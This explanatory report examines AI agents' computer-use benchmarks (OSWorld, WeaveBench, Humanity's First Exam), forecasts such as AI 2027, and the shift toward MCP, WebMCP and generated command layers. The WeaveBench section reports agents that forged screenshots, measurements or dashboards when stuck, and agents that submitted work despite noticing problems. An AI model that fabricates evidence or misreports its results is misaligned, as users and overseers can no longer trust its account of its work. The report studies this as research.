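The method also depends on longer tasks being harder, which is only partly true of computer use. XLANG Lab and Snorkel AI found that agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but often failed the short ones too. They conclude that trends from software tasks only partly carry over. METR had found a similar problem with video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a drop too small for a time horizon to mean much. If a task is hard because of something the agent has to see, its length may be a poor measure of its difficulty.

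### Lost constraints and skipped checks on OSWorld 2.0

When OSWorld 2.0 launched, agents completed none of the longest workflows. Strict scoring explains part of this, since partial scores stayed fairly high. But in the failed runs, agents also made mistakes that few people would attribute to difficulty controlling the mouse.

In the purchase-order task, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in the required format but missed a colleague's approval of one item. In the expense task, it kept track of much of the evidence across a long series of screens but got details of the daily allowances and attachments wrong before submitting. In the visa task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application when they could have asked the user for the missing financial evidence.

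Snorkel AI and XLANG Lab found that agents did worst when a task depended on hidden state, meaning facts that the instruction doesn't supply and the agent has to find and keep up to date. They also found that agents rarely corrected themselves. Every model they examined spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from and repairing errors. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

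Forgetting an allowance or skipping a final check looks like a general weakness. An agent that filed the claim through an API could do the same. Other failures are harder to classify:

- An agent that has to open a chat window to see new messages can miss one that a programmatic interface would have delivered to it as text. In that case the missed update is partly the harness's fault.
- Screenshots take up a lot of a model's context. An agent may lose an early detail because later images crowded it out, and it might have kept the same detail in a short text log.
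- The moving pop-up exposes a fault of the observe-and-act loop, and a faster loop could fix it without a better model.
- One task is to rebuild a metal bracket in FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. Agents read the dimensions and produced a plausible bracket with the wrong geometry. A script can make that mistake as easily as a mouse can.

The researchers described these failures after reading trajectories and didn't count how often each type occurred. Their analysis is good evidence that agents lose track of long tasks, but weaker evidence that this matters several times more than poor vision.

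A single overall score also hides differences between models. GPT-5.5 earned more credit than Opus 4.7 on tasks that need visual precision, 51.2% to 43.9%. Opus did better on tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user, 52.0% to 43.1%, though there are only six such tasks. GPT-5.5's lead on the visual tasks may not reflect better vision, because it does most of its work in code and may have calculated the layout.

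### Why so few WeaveBench failures look visual

Li and colleagues did count. They sorted 1,735 failed WeaveBench runs by three leading models, all in the OpenClaw harness, into five families:

| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as fabricated screenshots or measurements | 35.2% |
| Poor discipline over a long task, such as stopping too early | 30.4% |
| Reasoning errors, mostly imprecise work | about 21% |
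| Poor planning or choice of tools | about 10% |
| Visual grounding | under 4% |

These counts support their view that visual perception isn't the bottleneck, but are harder to reconcile with their other claim, that the GUI is the main constraint. The three models' best runs, pooled, support a milder version of that second claim. The models passed 23% of attempts (15 of 66) in the two most graphical fields, 3D work and design, and 32% (89 of 276) in the other six. Without GPT-5.5, the pass rate in the graphical fields would be considerably lower.

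Agents can make few grounding errors and still score lower on graphical work. An agent that avoids the GUI can't click in the wrong place, and Li and colleagues found that agents often didn't use their screen tools because a shell seemed "more controllable". If such an agent then writes a poor script for a design task, the failure counts as a bad choice of tools and not a visual error, even though the screen caused the trouble. 3D work is also hard in itself, because an agent has to understand the geometry however it enters the commands.

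Fabrication is even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues call it an alignment gap rather than a capability gap, meaning a fault in what the agent is inclined to do rather than in what it can do. The agent could have admitted skipping a deliverable and instead forged one. This describes the dishonesty fairly, but the agents mostly forged evidence when they were stuck. An agent that draws a fake dashboard may have been unable to read the real one or repair the server. More than a third of the failures therefore reveal little about which skill was missing.

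The mix of failures also differs between models. Reward hacking accounted for 46% of GPT-5.5's failures, while GPT-5.4's most common problem was poor discipline over long tasks, at 44%. These look like habits of particular models, and a developer might change them through training without making the model better at seeing or planning.

### Humanity's First Exam

A test of simple questions about pictures gives nearly the opposite result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models answered in a single turn without tools, so they did not have to click anything or keep track of a long task.

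An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A second AI judge put the visual share at 72%. This share is higher than the number of image prompts would explain. More than half of the prompts include an image, but even if all the non-visual errors came from text prompts, image prompts would still have drawn about twice as many wrong answers per prompt as text prompts.

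Extra reasoning helped little on vision tasks. Kelly and colleagues grouped the prompts into families of four similar questions, and a model passed a family only if it answered all four correctly on each of four tries, or 16 times in total. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of families it passed fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only three on vision tasks. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the candidate questions that tested vision, at 84%, and least accurate on the mathematical and algorithmic ones, at 76%.

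So models do have a visual weakness that has nothing to do with mouse control. This supports METR's later emphasis on perception, as do results from other tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgments about images, attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best score for recognizing text in images was 45.3%.

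The 73% and WeaveBench's 4% are both shares of failures, so they don't conflict. A model answering a one-step question about a picture can make few mistakes other than misreading the picture. A WeaveBench agent can also forget a requirement, stop early or fake a result, so visual errors make up a smaller share of its failures even if it reads images no better. It can also zoom in, take another screenshot or measure an image with code, none of which *Humanity's First Exam* allows. And WeaveBench counts an error as grounding only if the agent failed to locate something on the screen, which is narrower than misreading what is there.

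The 73% also reflects weak models more than strong ones. By the scores Kelly and colleagues report, the four lowest-scoring models produced half of all the failed answers, and the top five produced less than a tenth. Those five answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

If visual reliability were the main thing holding back the leading agents, the models that see best should also be the best at using computers. Four models have scores on both *Humanity's First Exam* and the offline version of OSWorld 2.1, and they come out in almost the reverse order:

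| Model | OSWorld 2.1, partial score | Vision families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 73.9% |

Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the OSWorld figures come from Anthropic, which makes the top two models. Refusals also lowered Opus 5.5's overall exam score by about four points. Still, an agent can evidently do well on desktop work even if it is fairly unreliable at counting mugs. Much of what it needs to see on a desktop is text and standard controls, and it can often check what it has read in another way.

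### OSWorld as a milestone in AI 2027

Forecasters have used OSWorld scores to gauge how fast AI is progressing in general. The best-known case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator, and that a fictional model called Agent-1, released in early 2026, would score 80%. It gives 80% as the level of a skilled non-expert in one footnote but 70% in another.

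*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) points out that the scenario's mid-2025 chapter makes only two concrete numerical predictions, a score on OSWorld and a score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Readers who wanted to check the scenario early therefore relied heavily on OSWorld.

Agents reached the predicted scores slightly late. CoACT-1's 60.8% was the best result in the official August 2025 figures quoted earlier. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) records 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and 70% four days later for Agent S3, a harness that ran GPT-5 ten times on each task and chose one attempt. Agents were late by a similar amount in reaching the 80% milestone. A reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario, quotes OpenAI's figure of 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. By late June, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%.

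But the forecast concerned the original OSWorld, and these scores come from the version that XLANG Lab repaired in July 2025. The repair raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to 35.8% and lowered Operator's from 38% to about 31%. Epoch AI adds that a further 10% of the task instructions have changed since then. Shifts of about seven points in either direction are bigger than the shortfall in August, so nobody can say to within a month or two when agents reached the predicted level. The evidence shows only that they reached it roughly on time, perhaps a few months late.

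Other forecasts from the same period were further apart. Epoch AI expected more than 85% by the end of 2025, which appears too optimistic, judging by GPT-5.4's score the following March. The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3% in June 2025, and agents had nearly reached that level by early October.

The AI 2027 scenario looked close to schedule on OSWorld, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found in early 2026 that progress across a wider set of quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best coding agents had scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%, and AI was speeding up AI research less than expected. The discussion doesn't mention OSWorld. The measures the group planned to follow closely include the length of coding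 tasks that models can do, the speed-up in AI research and the revenue of AI companies, all of which bear more directly than OSWorld on whether AI will automate its own development.

The scenario's description of Agent-1 has proved more accurate than the idea that 80% is a human level. It describes Agent-1 as bad at even simple long tasks, like a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". That description fits Claude Opus 4.8 quite well, since the model passed 80% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only about a fifth of the workflows on OSWorld 2.0. Epoch AI interprets OSWorld more modestly, saying that a near-perfect score would mean a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular open-source programs.

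The low scores of early 2025 were just as easy to mistake for weak general ability. An agent that failed more than half of OSWorld's tasks, which take a person about two minutes each, could belong to the same generation of models that completed software tasks that take a person an hour or more. Anyone using OSWorld to measure general ability would have judged those models to be about two years less advanced than their programming suggested.

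How much a lagging skill matters depends on the forecast. METR argues that the date at which AI automates research or the wider economy will probably depend on the last skills to improve, so the slowest field may deserve more attention than the average. Screen use could be one of those last skills for office jobs full of forms and unfamiliar programs. It is less likely to delay the automation of AI research, which researchers already do mostly in code and at the command line.

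## Whether future agents will still meet human interfaces

If screen use is one of the last skills agents acquire, its importance depends on how much software will still require it. Critics expect programmatic interfaces to take over, while defenders expect a lot of software to keep requiring screen use. Software companies, browser makers and courts will decide this, so no benchmark score can settle it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and much of it is about the next two years rather than the next decade.

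### The spread of MCP

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Dominic Farolino of Google wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all settled on it for connecting models to software. His comment appears in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of a design review by the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards. A member of the group said in September that Safari, Chrome and Firefox each had an MCP interface too.

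Even if MCP is widely supported, the available tools may not do everything a user needs. In Bechard and colleagues' study, ServiceNow's MCP server lacked tools needed for most of the ServiceNow tasks. Counting MCP servers would therefore exaggerate how much work agents can do through them.

Apple has gone furthest in avoiding the screen. According to Farolino, its Siri assistant operates Mac applications only through App Intents, functions that an application's developers declare in advance. Farolino was arguing for a similar design on the web, but this is still a good example because Apple could have had Siri read the accessibility tree instead.

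### How a web page declares a tool

WebMCP, a proposal led by Google and Microsoft, has a similar design. A web page registers some of its own functions as tools, and an agent in the browser calls them instead of looking for the right button. Despite its name, WebMCP uses only MCP's way of describing tools, not the protocol itself.

Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, explain how a page registers a tool in JavaScript. For a shop that wants agents to be able to answer "When did I last buy shampoo?", the code might look like this:

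```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "search_orders",
  description: "Find the customer's past orders of a product.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { product: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["product"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true },
  execute: async ({ product }) => findOrders(product)
});
```

The description gives the model the tool's purpose. The input schema lists the values the tool accepts, here one piece of text called `product`. `findOrders` stands for whatever code the shop uses to search its orders. The `readOnlyHint` label indicates the tool won't change anything. Another label, `consequentialHint`, marks actions like booking a flight, so the browser or agent can ask the user to confirm.

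An agent would then answer the question like this:

1. The user opens the shop's website while logged in, and the page registers its tools.
2. The agent asks the browser what tools the page has.
3. It calls `search_orders` with the value "shampoo".
4. The browser runs the shop's function inside the page, using the customer's existing login, and returns the matching orders.

Site owners can also turn an ordinary web form into a tool by adding labels to its HTML. But according to Chrome for Developers (2026), an agent has to visit a site to find out whether it has any tools, and the owner of a complicated site will probably have to rewrite some of its code. The owner also chooses which tools to offer, so a shop could provide one for adding goods to the cart but none for returning them.

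### Where WebMCP stands

In May 2026, Google planned to let websites try WebMCP with real visitors from Chrome 149 to 156 and to release it fully in Chrome 157 (*Intent to Experiment*). In September, Nabors (2026) noted in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that the proposal was a community group's draft and not yet on the W3C's standards track. In late October, the TAG still listed concerns for the developers to address "before WebMCP ships". According to Google's documentation, last updated on 26 November, the design may still change.

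OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare are already putting WebMCP into live products, according to *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026). Yoav Weiss, who is deploying it on Shopify storefronts, told the TAG that the storefronts already have tools for searching the catalogue, managing orders and looking up store policies. Because Shopify runs the software behind many shops, it can give tools to many websites at once.

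Farolino reported that pages in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times by early August. A page presumably registers its tools again each time someone loads it, so a few busy sites could account for most of the registrations. The figure also doesn't measure how often agents used the tools.

Apple opposes the WebMCP proposal, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is interested but wants changes. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* lists no browser with WebMCP turned on by default, and describes the proposal as very unlikely to reach every major browser in its current form.

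The team behind WebKit, Safari's engine, would rather improve web pages than give agents separate tools. In a response quoted in Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team argues that if an agent can't work out how to use a site, the site's HTML and accessibility labels are at fault. Fixing those would help disabled people as well as agents. A separate tool has only a description in ordinary language, and nothing guarantees that the tool matches it. Some TAG members similarly worry that site owners will neglect accessibility once agents have their own tools, or will build a "web for agents" that people can't use.

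Supporters reply that even with better labels, agents would still use extra tokens and time working through a page step by step. Idan Levin, whose company published a comparison of the two methods, told the TAG that agents working from page structure used about 5 to 10 times as many tokens as agents using WebMCP and took 4 to 5 times as long. The saving is plausible, given how much cheaper the terminal was in Bechard and colleagues' study, but it only applies where a site has the right tools.

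If the web develops as the WebKit team wants, future agents will still use pages made for people, but with more reliable labels. Agents would then need less skill at finding buttons in an image, and tests that use only screenshots would underestimate what agents could do on the web.

### CLI-Anything's generated commands

Desktop users don't always have to wait for a software company to offer tools. Yang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *CLI-Anything*, describe a method for building a set of commands on top of an existing graphical program. A coding agent can follow it:

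1. It looks beneath the windows and menus for something it can control directly, such as a scripting language, a readable file format or existing commands.
2. It writes commands based on what people make with the program, like layers, audio tracks or slides, along with commands that report the current state of the work.
3. It connects these to the real program, which runs without its window and produces the final file.
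4. It tests the finished files, because a program can report success and produce nothing.
5. It writes instructions so that other agents can find and use the commands.

The version for the 3D program Blender has 53 public commands. An agent can add a cube or place a camera with one command, and give the cube a metal surface with two. The layer stores the scene as structured text that the agent can read. It then converts the text into a Blender script and has Blender draw the result.

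Blender was a convenient choice because it already has a good scripting language. The card game *Slay the Spire II* has nothing similar, so Yang and colleagues put a small program inside the running game to read its state and carry out moves. For some moves, this program has to press the game's own buttons through code. An agent outside the game sees a list of cards and enemies and sends commands such as `play-card`. A missing API therefore isn't always a permanent obstacle. But an update to the game could break the connection, and few banks would let an agent insert code into their accounting software.

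By June 2026 the project's catalogue had 65 command layers built with this method or contributed by others, and 18 command-line tools from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues report that agents made 87.8% of the calls to the catalogue. They don't give the number of calls, so the percentage is weak evidence about how widely people use the catalogue.

Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, tested generated commands on 368 tasks in eight desktop programs. They compared CLI-Anything with their own system, ANIS, and with the programs' existing scripting interfaces. The model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a task counted as passed if any of three attempts succeeded:

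| Interface | Tasks passed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scripting interfaces | 68.5% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, basic commands | 72.3% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, basic and combined commands | 74.5% | 21,200 |

Wu and colleagues attribute 98.7% of CLI-Anything's failures to missing commands. For example, CLI-Anything had no command for creating a print layout in the mapping program QGIS. Wu and colleagues had an interest in their own system doing better, but *GUI vs. CLI* also traced most failures with CLI-Anything's commands to the commands themselves.

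They also write that most desktop applications have no general-purpose command line. Even so, agents do not always have to click. In this test, the model passed more than two thirds of the tasks through existing scripting interfaces. All eight programs are open source, though, so the result is weak evidence about closed commercial software.

### Agents that write their own tools

ANIS also automates much of the work of building commands. It lists the operations that a running program offers, has a language model write a command for each, and tries them out. After each trial it saves and reopens the file, and it keeps only the commands whose effects persist. Building the commands with Claude Opus 4.8 took 17 to 36 hours per program.

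ANIS then adds new commands as agents use the existing ones. If the same sequence appears in at least three requests, ANIS checks whether it serves a common purpose and, if so, turns it into a single command. Preparing a map for printing in QGIS, for example, used to take five operations (for the layout, map, legend, scale bar and title) and now takes one. Webwright's reusable scripts do something similar for websites.

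ANIS worked less well in the 3D design program FreeCAD, where the model passed 77.4% of the tasks with it, compared with 96.8% through the existing scripting interface. Many of FreeCAD's operations depend on objects created in an earlier step, and the automatic trials couldn't always recreate those conditions. Still, a day or so of computing per program costs little compared with paying developers to write hundreds of commands, and the cost will presumably fall as models improve.

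Ordinary updates are also making software easier to control with code. Wu and colleagues gave two models the same tasks in four releases of each of six programs. Both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six programs. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33% with QGIS 3.10 to 65% with QGIS 3.44, helped by clearer descriptions and an increase in ready-made operations from 272 to 440. The developers hadn't made these releases specifically for AI agents.

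### Why partial coverage leaves so many gaps

Even when most steps have a programmatic route, many whole jobs don't. If a share *c* of all steps has such a route and the gaps occur independently, the share of *n*-step jobs with a route for every step is *c*ⁿ:

| Steps with a programmatic route | 5-step jobs | 10-step jobs | 30-step jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
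| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

At 90% coverage, an agent that can't use a screen would get stuck in about two thirds of ten-step jobs.

In practice, gaps tend to cluster in particular programs. Suppose nine programs in ten have a route for everything and the tenth has none. Then 90% of the jobs that stay within one program have no gaps, however long they are. For jobs that use three programs, the share is about 73%. Bechard and colleagues found that agents with MCP tools did far better in ERPNext than in ServiceNow, which suggests that gaps cluster this way.

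Gaps can also be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. If every ten-step job ends with a confirmation that only works on screen, 90% of the steps can be done through an API, but none of the jobs can be completed that way. With 90% of steps covered, the share of jobs without gaps could be anywhere from 0% to 90% for ten-step jobs, and from 50% to 90% for five-step jobs. A single figure for API coverage would mean little without data on how the gaps are distributed.

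Some of those gaps don't require an agent that can click. For example, if a shop wants the customer to approve a payment in person, the agent should stop and wait.

When commands cover only some of the steps in a job, being able to use a screen helps an agent a lot, but the agent doesn't need to be very reliable at it. Suppose commands cover 90% of steps and always work, while each remaining step takes five clicks on a screen, each 98% reliable. The agent would then finish about 91% of ten-step jobs, compared with 35% if it couldn't use a screen.

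In existing estimates, programmatic routes cover half of the WebArena tasks that Song and colleagues examined and about seven in eight of Gu and colleagues' phone tasks. But researchers chose these tasks and programs for other purposes, not to represent office work in general, so the figures can't show whether the real share of steps with a programmatic route is closer to 60% or 95%.

### Old and closed software

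Yang and colleagues accept that their method won't work everywhere. Some programs come only as compiled code that hides its state, and an agent may have to operate those through the screen. *ClawGUI* (2026), which presents an agent for phones, also notes that some applications have no programmatic interface.

Agents may have to use an old, worse interface even when a program's latest version has a good one. At a company that still uses QGIS 3.10, agents have to use the interface with which Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only a third of the tasks. To give them the better one, someone has to install the update and check that nothing else breaks.

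These obstacles will probably shrink as coding agents improve, since an agent could write a missing connection or even replace the old program. How fast that happens depends on budgets and caution as well as on progress in AI. None of the studies here estimates how much work still goes through such software, so it is hard to say how important the obstacles are today.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

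Better coding agents don't help when a company prefers to keep agents out. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for the user. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorized to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

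Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had commercial as well as privacy concerns. Amazon complained that it had to filter out ad views by AI agents before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorized the access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August. In the decision, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the judges described how the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions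 for navigating the site. They concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken either law.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case goes back to the district court. Retail Insight Network notes that the judges ruled only on the facts before them and didn't set a general rule for AI agents.

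For now, the ruling favours agents that use the same pages as their users. It doesn't require Amazon to provide an API, and it doesn't stop Amazon from trying to detect and block the assistant by technical means. If other large sites refuse agents in the same way, using the ordinary page may be the only way for an agent to do business there. WebArena and OSWorld 2.0 use copies of websites, so they provide little evidence of how well agents would cope with sites that try to keep them out.

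### Design work and interface testing

An agent can look at its work without operating a GUI, which weakens what seems like the safest reason to expect screens to remain: visual work. With CLI-Anything's commands for Blender, an agent can change a scene, render a quick preview and look at the image. If it judges the lighting too harsh, it can change it with another command. Yang and colleagues say that some creative decisions still require "rich visual judgment", which is a reason to test how well models understand images, but only partly a reason to test how they use menus.

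An agent testing an interface still has to use it, because the interface is what the user wants to know about. If a pop-up hides a shop's payment button on small screens, an agent using the shop's WebMCP tools might complete the purchase without noticing, since it never needs the button. Adding tools for agents may even create more testing work, because the shop then has to check that buying through the tools does the same thing as buying through the interface.

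People do need interfaces tested, which justifies benchmarks that require an agent to use the screen. But this is probably a small part of what people want from agents, so it doesn't show that most future agents will need to use the screen.

### What current agent products use

Products from the leading companies combine these routes. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work through commands unless someone gives them screen tools. The companies' browser agents began by working through web pages. Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic released as a test in August 2025, relied on screenshots, page structure and simulated clicks and typing, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers’ hands at last*.

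Browser agents are now gaining tools as well. Nabors wrote in September 2026 that WebMCP works in ChatGPT's built-in browser. Google announced in May that Gemini in Chrome would "soon support" it (Chrome for Developers, *15 updates from Google I/O 2026*, 2026). On a site without tools, such an agent still has to read the page and operate its controls, as Comet currently does on Amazon and as agents presumably do on most of the web.

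It is less clear what happens when a site's tools can do only part of a task. A TAG reviewer complained that the WebMCP proposal mentions falling back on the page without specifying how an agent would know when to do so. *ClawGUI*'s phone agent follows a simple rule, using commands where an application allows them and the screen everywhere else. The public evidence about the three companies' products shows which routes are available, but not how often agents take each one in everyday use. Records of real sessions would be far more informative about this than launch announcements.

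### The next two years and the next decade

Most of the evidence that human interfaces will persist is about the present, so it is most useful for predicting the next two years. WebMCP is unfinished and Apple opposes it. Generated commands still leave gaps even in open-source programs with good scripting interfaces, and MCP servers often offer only part of what a product can do. Agents will therefore probably still need graphical interfaces at the end of 2028, at least for long jobs that cross several websites and programs, though they may use them for only a small share of their steps.

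Agents could move away from graphical interfaces quickly in some places. A coding agent can write commands for an open-source program on the user's own computer without anyone having to agree first, and a platform such as Shopify can add tools for agents to many shops at once. A benchmark made up mostly of LibreOffice and GIMP tasks may therefore stop resembling how agents use those programs long before agents stop needing a screen elsewhere.

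Today's lists of tools and commands are a poor guide to what agents will use in ten years. There is better evidence that direct connections will replace graphical interfaces: they save time and money, and the missing ones are getting cheaper to write. Companies also replace much of their software over a decade, and they could require new systems to work with agents. But they would have less reason to pay for new software if agents got better at using screens and could, for example, fill in an old expense form quickly and reliably.

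Companies could keep refusing to offer agents an API for commercial reasons even after the technical gaps close. Amazon, for example, could offer one to shopping agents whenever it wanted to. Whether it does will depend on how much it gains from purchases by the agents' users, how much advertising revenue it loses, and whether courts keep allowing agents to use its ordinary website.
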